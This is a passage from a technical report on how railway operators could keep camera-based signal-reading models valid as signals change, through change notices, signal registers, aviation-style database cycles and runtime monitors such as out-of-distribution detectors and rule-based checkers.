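In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported. The public account describes what the cars did but doesn't attribute it to outdated training data, even though the closure was a change to the road. The cars may have failed to recognise the barriers, recognised them but planned the wrong route, or used maps that didn't include the closure. Only the first of these would be a loss of accuracy in perception, and a model trained on many recent closures could still make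 that mistake.

For that reason, the case doesn't belong among the measured losses. It does show that an incident in service involves the whole vehicle and the information it receives from outside, not just the detector that an experiment isolates.

### Applying the results to a new signal housing

None of these figures can be used as the error rate for a new housing. Most are AP scores, which combine missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes across all confidence thresholds. A signal reader in service would use one threshold and combine many frames, so an AP of 35 doesn't mean that it would read 35% of signals correctly. The detectors are also far less accurate than an authorised reader would have to be. A railway that relies on an error limit of 10⁻⁴ needs to notice a rise to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and an experiment whose detector misses half the signals from the start can't show how likely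 such a small rise is.

The experiments do give a reason not to assume that the loss will be small. In the earlier example, a reader would misread 5% of new housings, and 80 new housings on a network of 40,000 signals would push the overall error rate past 2 × 10⁻⁴. If new housings reduced accuracy as much as the new Austrian pictograms did, giving an error rate of about 20%, only 20 housings would be needed to pass that level. At three to five renewals a day, crews could install that many within a week.

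A short trial on the first few installations would probably expose a loss that large. A reader that misreads 20% of new housings has less than a 5% chance of reading 14 independent ones correctly. However, a clean result on those 14 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The trial could therefore catch a bad reader early, but it would be far too small to restore the original accuracy claim.

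## Managing known changes to the railway before trains meet them

A trial on the first few new housings would expose a bad signal reader only after trains started meeting them. The operator could test earlier, because designing, approving, ordering and installing a new signal all leave records. Railways already use these records to prepare human drivers. A similar process could prepare trained models, but it would require information that drivers don't need.

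### How drivers learn about new signals

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/773* (2019) sets common rules for running trains in the European Union. It requires each train operator to keep a Route Book, which describes the lines its drivers use and the equipment beside them. The infrastructure manager supplies the information, is responsible for its completeness and accuracy, and must report any change that affects train operations as soon as it knows about the change. The operator then updates the Route Book and instructs the drivers concerned. If an update misses the agreed deadline, the infrastructure manager must also inform the driver directly. It must warn drivers in real time about last-minute changes to lineside equipment.

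In Britain, specialists assess a new signal before drivers hear about it. RSSB's *Rail Industry Standard for Signal Sighting Assessment Requirements* (2016) sets out how they confirm that lineside signals are compatible with the vehicles and operations on a route. Network Rail uses the process for new signals, for alterations that affect how well drivers can see a signal, and after certain incidents in which a train has passed a signal at danger. Under its detailed specification, it assesses whether drivers will be able to read and understand the proposed signal. In a separate assessment of the whole layout, companies use RSSB's *Lineside Signalling Layout Driveability Assessment Requirements* to help judge whether a planned change to the layout, or to how they use it, suits the task of driving.

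Network Rail's *National Operating Procedure (NOP) 3.04* (2017) governs how the company announces significant alterations to signals and track. Staff identify the need for a signalling notice, draft and validate it, and send the final version to the staff of passenger and freight operators, control-room staff, signallers and anyone else who has to be on or about the line. The notice supplements the Weekly Operating Notice, and the same information doesn't normally appear in both. The procedure doesn't cover training people to apply the notice, so their employers have to arrange that separately.

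Notices can be very precise. RailSafe's *Weekly Notice WN 11* (2026), from New South Wales, records that workers at Medlow Bath renewed a set of points and moved them about 1.079 metres towards Sydney, and it includes a diagram for drivers. The notice is dated 9 March and covers work since 23 February, although an earlier notice may have announced the work in advance. RailSafe's *Weekly Notice/NLA index* (2026) lists changes by location, description and implementation date, with entries back to at least 2017. An operator could search such a list for every change made since developers collected the model's test set.

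Publishing a change doesn't ensure that drivers are ready for it. ATSB's *Lack of training provided to train drivers*, a confidential report to Australia's transport safety investigator, alleges that an operator failed to train its drivers for a new section of track. The rail safety regulator had received a similar report about an upgraded section in 2022. The operator replied that drivers in doubt can always ask their supervisor. A signal-reading model can't ask for help unless its designers build in a way to do so.

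### What a trained model would need

These arrangements are designed for people, who know what two red lights mean whatever surrounds them. The European duty covers changes that affect train operations, and Network Rail's notices cover significant alterations. A new signal housing that shows the same lights in the same place may not count as either. But it could affect how well a model recognises the signal, and the Austrian road-sign experiment suggests that people can't reliably predict which visual details a model depends on. If a model has to recognise the signals, the process therefore has to record what each one looks like, as well as where it is and what it means.

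The operator would need a register that gives the design of every signal on its routes and links each design to the images in the test set. Europe's existing register of railway infrastructure (RINF) could provide part of this. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Technical Annex of the RINF Application Guide* (2026) gives four parameters for a signal: its name, type, orientation and distance from the danger point beyond it. None is specifically for the housing or the lamps. The type parameter could cover these, but only if its categories distinguished signals by appearance as well as function.

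RINF lets infrastructure managers attach dates to a characteristic to show when it applies, so they could enter a new housing before crews install it. The European Commission also intends operators to base their Route Books on RINF once the data are available.

A register works only if the infrastructure manager is required to report every change to a signal's visible parts, including replacements that drivers would hardly notice. Reports would have to arrive early enough for testing, and they would need to come with photographs or access to a sample, because a track diagram doesn't show the housing.

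Before installation, the developer would run the model on images of the new design. Picard and colleagues recommend collecting data with equipment as close as possible to what the system will use in operation, and justifying any difference. Photographs from the signal's manufacturer could therefore give an early warning but couldn't replace a test with the train's own type of camera. This check would fit naturally into the sighting assessment. The assessment form in Sydney Trains' *Inspection and Testing of Signalling* has signature lines for train crewing, human factors and signal design, among others. A railway with signal-reading trains could add a line for the engineer responsible for the model.

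If the model hasn't passed its tests by the time the signal enters service, the operator would have to stop using the model on the affected routes, including on trains diverted onto them. Under the European rules, companies must be able to confirm that the vehicle and the driver's route knowledge are suitable before they divert a train in real time. If the train has a signal reader, they would also have to check that the model has passed its tests on every signal design along the new route.

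British rail regulation has a precedent for rechecking a permission when the railway changes. Some companies are exempt from using the Train Protection and Warning System, which can brake a train that passes a signal at danger. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) monitors these exemptions to make sure they stay valid after changes to signalling, rolling stock or speed restrictions.

### Replacing one gantry

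Suppose an infrastructure manager plans to replace a gantry that carries four signals, and the new signals have a housing that is missing from the test set. Twenty trains with signal readers use the line and together make 9,000 readings a day, 40 of them of signals on this gantry. As in the earlier example, tests support an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ for the old housings, and the safety case allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ overall.

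A year before the work, the infrastructure manager enters the new housing in the register with its planned date and notifies the operator. The operator compares the entry with the test set and finds no images of that design.

The gantry accounts for 0.44% of all readings. Because the error rate on the new housing is unknown, the overall error rate could be as high as about 0.45%, more than 20 times what the safety case allows. This gantry alone is enough to fail the impact check, so the model needs testing.

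The infrastructure manager sets up a sample signal at a depot, and the developer uses the train's camera to film each indication by day and by night. If the model often misreads the sample, the developer has most of a year to retrain it. Good results are encouraging, but a single signal at a depot doesn't reproduce the background, distance and curve at the real gantry.

The ban begins when the new gantry enters service. Drivers read the gantry's signals themselves. The model also reads them but doesn't control the train, and engineers compare its readings with the true indications. At 40 readings a day, collecting 299 takes eight days. If the model makes no mistakes and the readings can be treated as independent, its error rate at the gantry is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The limit on its overall error rate then drops to about 0.014%, which the safety case allows.

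However, EPSF wants a limit for each dangerous output. If 5% of the readings at the gantry are carrés, trains meet only two a day there, so collecting 299 would take 150 days. Eight days of similar weather would also represent the scope of use poorly. The operator could save time by arranging for signallers to show carrés to test trains at night. Crews could also put up the new gantry before it is needed, so that trains can film it while drivers still obey the old one.

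An operator with drivers on board could tolerate a ban of eight days or even five months, because the drivers would drive the trains themselves, but a driverless train couldn't use the route during the ban. A year's notice therefore helps only if someone collects images during that year.

### The learning expiry period

EPSF expects the authorisation file to cover this kind of planning. The applicant must address what the note calls the "learning expiry period" by describing the measures that will keep the learning valid for the situations trains encounter, but EPSF doesn't ask for an expiry date.

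A fixed expiry period for the model's learning would be hard to justify on its own. At the earlier estimate of three to five renewals a day, Britain would replace 84 to 140 signals in four weeks, while a quiet branch line might stay the same for years. It makes more sense for the learning to expire on a route when an untested design appears there. A regular review would still be useful as a second safeguard, because some changes happen too gradually to be tied to a specific date.

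EPSF leaves open whether the existing procedure for assessing changes is enough for equipment that supplies the model's input, such as the camera. The same question arises for new signals.

The existing process is probably necessary in both cases, because it makes someone consider safety before the change happens, but it is unlikely to be sufficient. The person who proposes the change has to realise that it could affect a model, and a signal engineer or windscreen supplier may not know that the model exists. Someone also has to keep a running total of such changes, because 80 new housings across the network were enough to break the limit in the earlier example, although each replacement would have looked minor.

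### Expiry dates in aviation

Aviation has managed a similar problem for decades. An aircraft's navigation database contains runways, routes and approach procedures, all of which can change. National authorities publish operationally significant changes on a fixed cycle, normally 28 days, and send them out well in advance. *AMC2 SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), says crews should check before a flight that the database is current and includes the routes they need, and may use an expired one only under certain conditions. The CAA's *GM2 CAT.IDE.H.355 Management of aeronautical databases* adds that operators should distribute current, unaltered databases to every aircraft that requires them.

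The companies that prepare these databases follow a standard called ED-76A in Europe and DO-200B in the United States. According to Picard and colleagues, it calls for requirements on the data's accuracy, resolution, protection against corruption, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. It also covers how the data are processed, including staff competence and the qualification of software tools, and the audits and reviews that check this processing. Compliance shows that a company handled the data properly, but not that the original data were right. In its *Statement of ARINC 424 Type 1 Database Release*, for example, Lufthansa Systems certifies that it built a database for the eighth cycle of 2026 from national authorities' data and checked it under its DO-200B plan.

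Railways could copy the calendar by putting new signal designs into service only on published dates. A train could then check before departure that its list of designs was current, and an old list would expire automatically.

Picard and colleagues point out that a completeness requirement such as "all runways and taxiways" at French airports is easy to state and verify. Data companies can therefore say exactly what is missing. NAVBLUE's *Omitted Notification Bulletin* (2026) identifies a satellite-based approach to runway 16 at one Canadian airport that the company has left out of its database. A train operator could list missing signal designs just as exactly, and Picard and colleagues give all the track signals in an area as another easily verified requirement.

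Nobody can list every image a design could produce in different light, weather and surroundings. Picard and colleagues conclude that a statistical criterion for sampling has to replace strict completeness. The register can therefore show that the test set includes the new housing, but not that it includes enough variation in the housing's appearance.

A machine-learning model is also harder to update than a navigation database. A new database leaves the navigation software unchanged, and engineers can verify some of that software's properties without looking at the data. A model's behaviour, however, depends largely on its training images. Adding pictures of one housing and retraining could change how the model recognises all the others, so a developer can't issue a new model every 28 days as routinely as a new database. Each version would need its own tests, and possibly a new authorisation.

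### Who has to act and who pays

In the gantry example, the infrastructure manager knows about the change, but the operator runs the trains, a leasing company may own them, and the manufacturer probably holds the model and its test set. ORR describes a similar division in digital signalling, where different companies may own the trackside equipment and the matching equipment on the train. It warns that the companies' different requirements and budgets could cause problems with renewals, maintenance and later improvements. A camera works with existing signals, but it still makes the train depend on the appearance of equipment whose owner never agreed to keep it the same.

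European law only partly divides the duties. The infrastructure manager must provide information, and the operator must make sure its vehicles are compatible with the route, taking changes to the infrastructure into account. The European Commission also prohibits infrastructure managers from requiring technical checks for route compatibility beyond an agreed list. An infrastructure manager could therefore require every signal-reading train to be checked against a new housing only if the list included such a check.

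The train's authorisation doesn't oblige the infrastructure manager to announce purely visual changes. EPSF allows an applicant to pass constraints on to the train's operator or maintainer, but doesn't mention passing them on to the infrastructure manager. Such a duty would probably need a new rule or a contract.

These rules leave open who pays for the tests. There is a good case for charging the train operator, which chose a camera-based system and benefits from it. If infrastructure managers had to pay for retesting every model, they might keep old signals in service even when new ones were safer for everybody else. But an infrastructure manager that pays nothing has little reason to limit the number of designs or give long notice, and it can provide a sample signal far more cheaply than each operator could. The infrastructure manager could reasonably pay for the register, the notices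 and access to samples, and each operator could pay for testing its own model.

A certified testing body could reduce the cost further by maintaining images of every signal design for all operators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its rules for aeronautical data providers partly to avoid similar duplication, in which both the authority and the operators that buy the data check the same provider. The testing body would have to keep its test images secret from developers, and it would still need separate images for cameras that differ substantially.

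### Changes that no notice announces

Even a perfect notification system would miss foliage and vandalism. RSSB's *Making sure signals and lineside signs are clear and visible* describes new requirements for reporting the risks from foliage and vandalism, and guidance on what to do until someone corrects the problem. These reports help, but someone has to notice the obstruction first, and by then trains may have been passing it for weeks.

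Finished work can also differ from the plan. The Sydney Trains form has separate spaces for a signal's design location and its actual location. Similarly, a register for signal readers would have to record what crews installed. If crews fit a different housing because the planned one is out of stock, a register based on the order will be wrong, and the operator will lift the ban after testing the wrong design.

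Late changes are a particular problem for driverless trains. The infrastructure manager's last resort under the European rules is to contact the driver, so a train without one would need a control centre that can receive the message and stop the train in time.

Some changes happen outside the railway. The owner of a building behind a signal may put up a red illuminated sign and have no reason to tell the infrastructure manager. A train's camera may then be the first railway equipment to record the change.

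## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the train is running

If nobody announces a change to the line, equipment on the train has to detect it. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation, can judge each image separately and raise an alarm when a signal looks unlike the training images. It can also collect images over hours or days and test whether the collection as a whole still resembles the training images.

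The first method is needed for a new housing, which makes only one signal look odd. The second is needed for an ageing camera, which alters every image too slightly for any single one to look wrong. Unlike tests that measure the error rate directly, neither method requires the correct reading of any signal. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), explains that correct answers are often unavailable in service, so engineers use changes in the data as a stand-in for accuracy.

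### Scoring a single image

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to build the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples for a road-sign reader sold in Europe. The first is a Chinese sign, which is outside the reader's scope of use. The second is a rare European sign, which is within that scope, but the model may have been trained on too few examples to learn it. The third is a sign the model fails to learn because of the way its developers trained it. A monitor that compares images with the training database could catch the first two, but it may miss the third because that sign may resemble images in the database.

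The monitor first turns the image into a list of numbers, z, often the values in one of the network's inner layers. It then measures how far z lies from the training images. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average list for the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those lists, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A difference of 10 units adds much less to the distance if the number often varies by 10 than if it hardly varies. Other monitors use the distance to the nearest few training images.

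Engineers then score familiar images that they kept out of training and set a threshold that, say, 1% of them exceed. In service, the monitor will raise a false alarm on about 1% of familiar images, as long as conditions stay the same. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of new housings, and nobody can measure that share without images of the new housing.

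*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) instead sets the threshold so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of failures. But this guarantee weakens as the total variation distance between the calibration data and the data in service grows, so the monitor can go out of date for the same reason as the model.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the scope of use. The second, an out-of-distribution monitor, measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The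 third compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways absent from its training data. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged some images that the network got wrong, amounting to 4.1% of the test set, and others that it got right, amounting to 15.0%. The table converts these figures into shares of the wrong and correct results.

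| Monitor | Share of wrong results flagged | Share of correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of use | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The out-of-distribution monitor flagged wrong and correct results at almost the same rate, so its alarms were almost no help in telling whether the network had made a mistake. Many of the flagged images may have been unusual, but the network could often handle them.

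The monitor rejected many more images when the team degraded them. With the mildest level of random noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the network was still right on 68% of them. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors. The team chose a simple monitor to illustrate the principle, so a more elaborate one might do better. But Dario and colleagues conclude that any of the three still loses too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

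### SMIRK, a braking system with a monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete system built around such a monitor. SMIRK brakes a simulated car for pedestrians on country roads. When its radar finds an object in the car's path, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. The monitor then checks whether the detected object resembles the training examples, and the car brakes only if it does.

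The monitor is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. SMIRK's version compresses the input by about 97%, so it can rebuild only the kinds of picture it has learned. The score is the average squared difference between the N original pixel values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x′ᵢ:

score = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The monitor rejects anything that scores above 0.004. At first, the developers gave it the entire image. That worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object changed the total score too little. They then gave it only the area inside the box that the pedestrian network draws around an object. They also turned the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably tell a pedestrian from a cylinder, probably because few training images showed pedestrians that close.

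A separate team tested the result on new simulated images. For objects within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. It also increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them involved one figure, a male construction worker.

The training images showed only three human figures, none of them a construction worker. The pedestrian network still recognised the worker in all but 54 of about 67,600 images, but the monitor rejected him in more than 2,500 of the images where the network had recognised him. The businesswoman in the same test was also absent from the training images, yet the monitor rejected her only 13 times. The monitor's rejections were therefore a poor guide to whether the network could recognise a person.

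SMIRK still met its requirements, which allow it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian, it braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. The misses occurred because an alarm in SMIRK cancels the braking. Its developers wanted to prevent needless emergency stops, which can be fatal on a road. On a train, an alarm about a signal would have to make the train more cautious, so a false alarm would mainly cause delay.

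### What a false-alarm rate means for a train

In the earlier example, 20 trains made 9,000 signal readings a day, or 450 per train. The table shows how many false alarms those readings would produce.

| False-alarm rate per signal | One train | Twenty trains |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 86 a day | 1,710 a day |
| 5% | 23 a day | 450 a day |
| 1% | 4 or 5 a day | 90 a day |
| 0.01% | 1 in about 22 days | About 1 a day |

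Research papers often report detection at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a train that passes 30 signals an hour, that would mean a false alarm about every 40 minutes. If the model misreads one signal in 10,000, even a monitor that caught every misreading would raise 500 false alarms for each one.

The rates in the table are per signal, but most monitors score individual frames. With 250 frames per approach and a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, 92% of approaches would contain at least one false alarm if the frames were independent. The true figure would be lower because the frames are not independent, but engineers would still have to combine the frame scores and measure the false-alarm rate for complete approaches.

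### Noticing that the stream of images has changed

To detect a gradual change, a monitor can compare recent images with old ones in a two-sample test. It takes one measurement from each image, such as brightness, and calculates F(t), the share of images with a value of at most t. This is the empirical distribution function. The monitor calculates it for the old and new images and measures the gap between the two curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any point:

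D = max |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

For a single measurement, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two samples' cumulative distribution curves. Two samples from the same source also differ a little by chance, so the monitor has to estimate how large a distance chance could produce. One way is to mix the old and new images, divide them randomly into two groups many times, and recalculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is very low, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

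Suppose brightness follows a bell curve and an ageing camera lowers it by a tenth of a standard deviation. A single-image monitor set to flag the darkest 1% of images would then flag 1.3%, a change an operator could easily overlook. The gap between the curves is about 0.04. With a large sample of old images and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would begin to detect this gap after roughly 1,200 independent signals, which one train passes in less than three days.

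The same test is poor at finding new housings. If 0.2% of encounters are with new housings, enough to invalidate the safety case in the earlier example, the gap can't exceed 0.002, so the test would need about 460,000 signals, or 51 days of readings from all 20 trains. It would take even longer in practice, because the trains keep passing the same signals.

A test can also detect changes that don't matter. Images from a December evening will differ from a database that covers the whole year, even if the model is equally accurate on both. The operator would have to compare evening images with evening images from the database. The operator would also have to allow for repeated testing, because at a p-value cut-off of 0.01, daily tests on 20 trains would give a false alarm about every five days.

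### SafeML

SafeML is a family of methods that apply these distances to trained models. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the usual procedure. The monitor collects incoming data in a buffer and compares its empirical distribution with that of a trusted dataset. It uses bootstrapping, or repeated random resampling, to check that the measured distance is statistically valid. The user sets one or more thresholds in advance, and the system accepts the model's decisions while the distance stays below the lowest threshold.

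In SafeML's early experiments, accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew. That correlation doesn't give an upper limit on the error rate at any particular distance, so it can't replace a demonstrated accuracy. *Q-SafeML* (2025) calls choosing the thresholds a remaining challenge, although researchers have proposed ways to automate the choice. The paper also reports that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

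*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to single images of German road signs. After the classifier identifies a sign, the monitor compares the photograph's red, green and blue values with those in training images of the same sign. It calculates a Wasserstein distance and a p-value for each colour, and flags the photograph as unreliable if the lowest p-value is 0.01 or less. In one case, the monitor flagged a very dark photograph in which the classifier had mistaken one kind of sign for another.

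The experiment focused on photographs that the classifier had misread, so it gives no overall false-alarm rate. The paper's few examples include flagged photographs that the classifier had read correctly. More such cases seem likely, because one photograph normally has a narrower range of colours than thousands of training images combined. A test designed for a buffer could wrongly flag this ordinary difference as a change.

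### Signals that look familiar and signals that nobody scores

A network can misread signals on a new gantry even when the monitor gives the image a low novelty score. For example, a new housing for stop signals might have the same outline as an old one that mostly showed green. A network that relies on the outline may read the stop signal as green, while a monitor that measures brightness and edges scores the image as normal. An alarm threshold can't catch this error because the score is low.

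A monitor like SMIRK's examines only the area inside the box around a detected object, so it cannot score a signal that the network never detects. A monitor that scores the whole image can still run, but the signal may take up only a tiny part of the picture.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured this weakness for detecting people in ordinary photographs. They tested how often a monitor gives a higher alarm score to an image in which the detector missed someone than to one in which it missed nobody. Guessing would achieve 50%, and three standard out-of-distribution scores achieved between 52.5% and 54.3%.

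The team then trained a monitor specifically to predict misses. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and raises an alarm when the two are inconsistent. This monitor reached 92.9%. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

The monitor did less well on cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar kinds of image, with an average score of 80.3%. In the unfamiliar images it accepted, the detector found only 34.2% of people, up from 29.1% without the monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and new conditions, but its results contradict this. The method also has to be trained on examples of past misses, which a signal-reader developer could collect for old housings but not for one that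 doesn't exist yet.

A second model can also analyze the image independently. *RailVQA* (2026) describes an example from automatic train operation in which the usual detector found no objects in 20 consecutive frames. The system marked the detector as unreliable and prompted a large image-and-text model to ignore the detector's output. The large model found a bicycle lying across the rails. This is a single staged case, so it gives no detection rate. Frames without obstacles are normal on a railway, so a system that called the second model after every empty result would run it almost constantly.

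### Comparing the readings with a map

A map of expected signals addresses the missing-signal problem more directly. If the train's position is known and the map shows a signal ahead, the lack of a reading is itself a reason to stop, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise anything in the image.

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested this idea in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) for KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for autonomous trains. They simulated a train in a shunting yard and ran a real detector on video frames of the track. The control program stopped the train if the detector found no signal at a mapped position, and ignored any signal detected elsewhere.

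Without the map, the train never reached the first real signal in any of the 500 runs, because the detector kept reporting stop signals that weren't there. Every run was therefore safe, but the train was useless. With the map, it travelled almost 40 times as far on average, and 82.8% of runs were safe. In the other 17.2%, the simulation reached a situation where an accident might have occurred. The team attributes this high rate of unsafe runs to its imperfect detector and to signals that the detector still missed.

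A map can also go out of date. If the infrastructure manager removes a signal that is still on the map, the train stops unnecessarily but safely. If the manager adds a signal that isn't on the map, the KI-LOK program will ignore a correct reading of it, and the train could pass it at red. The program could obey unmapped stop signals instead, but then false detections would stop the train again. The map therefore needs the same prompt notices of changes as the register of signal designs.

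The map check also can't show whether the network has read the signal correctly. A map may list a signal at a certain kilometre, but it can't list which lights are showing, because they change from one train to the next. If the network finds the signal but reads a carré as green, the check still passes.

### Checking a reading against written rules

Another KI-LOK component checks the detector's results. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) gives rules for three German signs, Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7. Sh0 means stop, and the other two allow the train to pass. All three contain a pair of semicircles, and only the angle differs.

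The detector passes the checker an image, a box around the sign and the sign's name. The checker crops the image to the box, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines in it. For Sh0, it looks for two separate shapes of suitable size whose areas and angles differ by no more than about 20%. Both shapes must lie within 18 degrees of horizontal. The expected angle is 45 degrees for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. If no pair fits, the checker rejects the reading. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

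The team generated 28,283 test images by distorting pictures of the signs and pasting them onto scenes filmed from trains. With the smallest of three detectors, the checker reduced false detections from 4,597 to 2, but it also rejected 15% of the correct detections, which lowered the share of all signs correctly found from 58% to 50%. The checker doesn't help with signs that the detector missed, since the detector passes it no box for them.

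When Gruteser and colleagues added this checker to the mapped train, the share of safe runs fell from 82.8% to 63.0%. They traced the drop to a signal that changes as the train approaches. The detector first correctly reads the signal as permission to pass, and the train accepts this reading. When the signal changes to stop, the checker wrongly rejects the new reading, so the train continues on the old permission. After the team exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of runs were safe, and the difference from the 82.8% without the checker could be due to chance. A better design would also cancel an earlier permission whenever the checker rejects a new reading.

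### A checker based on track geometry

Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presents a stricter version from the International Union of Railways (UIC) and the French safety-software company CLEARSY, which finds how far the track ahead is free. A trained network proposes a path in an image from one camera. A conventional program, the safety controller, then looks for the rails along that path in an image from a second camera. It checks that they are parallel, 1,435 mm apart and no steeper or more curved than a railway allows. If it can't verify the path, it outputs a free distance of zero.

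The network learned from only 650 images generated with a train game and was about 90% accurate. Safety "relies solely on the controller", according to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), so the network's accuracy should affect only how often the train can move. Engineers can check the controller with established methods for safety software.

The argument depends on the assumption that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart, which isn't quite true. A person lying between the rails or a branch hanging above the track might leave both rails visible. The project is a proof of concept, and a product would use more sensors, but the controller would still need an explicit check for such cases.

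Henon says the method suits problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Signals only partly fit this description. Once the network has located the lamps, a program could check their colours and positions against the official combinations, but the program would have to rely on the network to find the right signal for the train's track.

### Whether written rules go out of date

Written rules can go out of date too, but engineers can read them to see what they depend on. The KI-LOK rules use the shape and angle of the semicircles, so a new post should make no difference. A new version that formed each semicircle from separate LEDs could make the rules fail, because the program might trace many small outlines instead of two large ones. A signal engineer who knew the rules could predict this before installation, but even the developers of a neural network might not be able to predict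 how it would respond to such a change.

Track gauge is an even more stable basis, since a railway can't change it without rebuilding its tracks and trains. For signals, a rule based on the colour and arrangement of the lamps would be less affected by EPSF's new housing than one based on the board. It could still fail if a new LED had a slightly different colour, or if a short camera exposure fell between a lamp's pulses.

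An outdated rule that rejects a correct reading is safe only if the rejection makes the train run more cautiously. CLEARSY's controller meets this condition because it falls back to a distance of zero. The simulation showed that the KI-LOK checker meets it for permission signs but not for stop signs. Outdated rules can also accept a wrong reading. If the authorities gave an existing pattern of lights a new meaning, or if two signals on a gantry swapped tracks, every shape and colour would still pass the check.

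### Reacting to an alarm

Arshadizadeh and colleagues connect their road-sign monitor to a range of reactions, including continuing with caution, braking hard and switching to a more basic driving mode. A probability model chooses among them using the monitor's result, the speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. In their main example, the speed and distance were normal, but the alarm alone made the basic mode the most likely choice, at 54%. They describe a false alarm as non-disruptive because the vehicle only becomes more careful. On a railway, however, 23 false alarms per train per day would probably be disruptive.

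Suppose a train at 160 km/h brakes at 0.7 m/s² and accelerates again at 0.4 m/s². A full stop delays it by almost a minute and a half, even if it restarts immediately. If 23 false alarms a day each caused a full stop, the train would lose more than half an hour a day and delay the trains behind it. Slowing to 80 km/h delays it by about 22 seconds, plus any time lost while it holds the lower speed.

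Slowing the train gives the camera more images and may help in rain, just as drivers under the French rules slow down until they can read a signal with certainty. It helps less with a new signal housing, because the design is as unfamiliar to the model at 20 metres as at 200.

The train may not be able to stop in time. It needs 1.4 km to stop in this example, and the camera in an earlier example first captured the signal from 400 metres away. The train would have to rely on the previous signal. If that was green, the next one should normally be no more restrictive than a warning (avertissement), so the train could treat the unreadable signal as a warning and prepare to stop at the one after. This works only if the model read the previous signal correctly.

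The train could also hand the decision to a person. A driver on board can look at the signal. For driverless trains, a remote operator would need video quickly enough for it to be useful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 trains would generate 450 requests over a 15-hour day, or one every two minutes. Operators who see hundreds of harmless alarms may start to approve them without looking properly.

An alarm that is too unreliable to control a train could still help the operator find changes along the line. At the rebuilt gantry in the earlier example, trains make 40 readings a day. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator would expect about two alarms a day there before the work. If the monitor flagged 95% of readings of the new housing, there would be 38. Some old signals might also trigger alarms constantly because they look unusual, so the operator should compare the number of alarms at each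 place with that place's own history. This comparison would reveal an unannounced housing within a day, but only after trains had passed it, and only if the housing looked unfamiliar to the monitor.

### The missing monitor in safe.trAIn

By 2025, the safe.trAIn railway project still lacked the real-time monitor for data drift that its own safety argument required. The monitor Zeller and Schnitzer describe would also have to detect a significant fall in the model's performance, and the project had not applied the existing methods for that either.

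The project also couldn't demonstrate that the detector was reliable in rare situations. Demonstrating this would require dependable out-of-distribution detection in service. The project didn't address runtime monitoring of the model's uncertainty.

Adding an existing method would not close these gaps by itself. The developers would also have to choose thresholds for their own cameras and lines, then measure how many changes the monitor misses and how often it stops the train unnecessarily. Gradual changes are also harder to detect in real time. In the camera example, even a well-chosen statistical test needed more than two days of readings from one train before it could begin to detect the fall in brightness.

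## Detecting a rise in the error rate

Input checks can show that the images have changed, but not whether the model still reads them correctly. To find that out, the operator has to compare at least some readings with what the signals showed. This requires correct answers, or labels, for images from trains in service, and a rule for deciding when misreadings are too frequent to be due to chance.

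### Where correct answers come from

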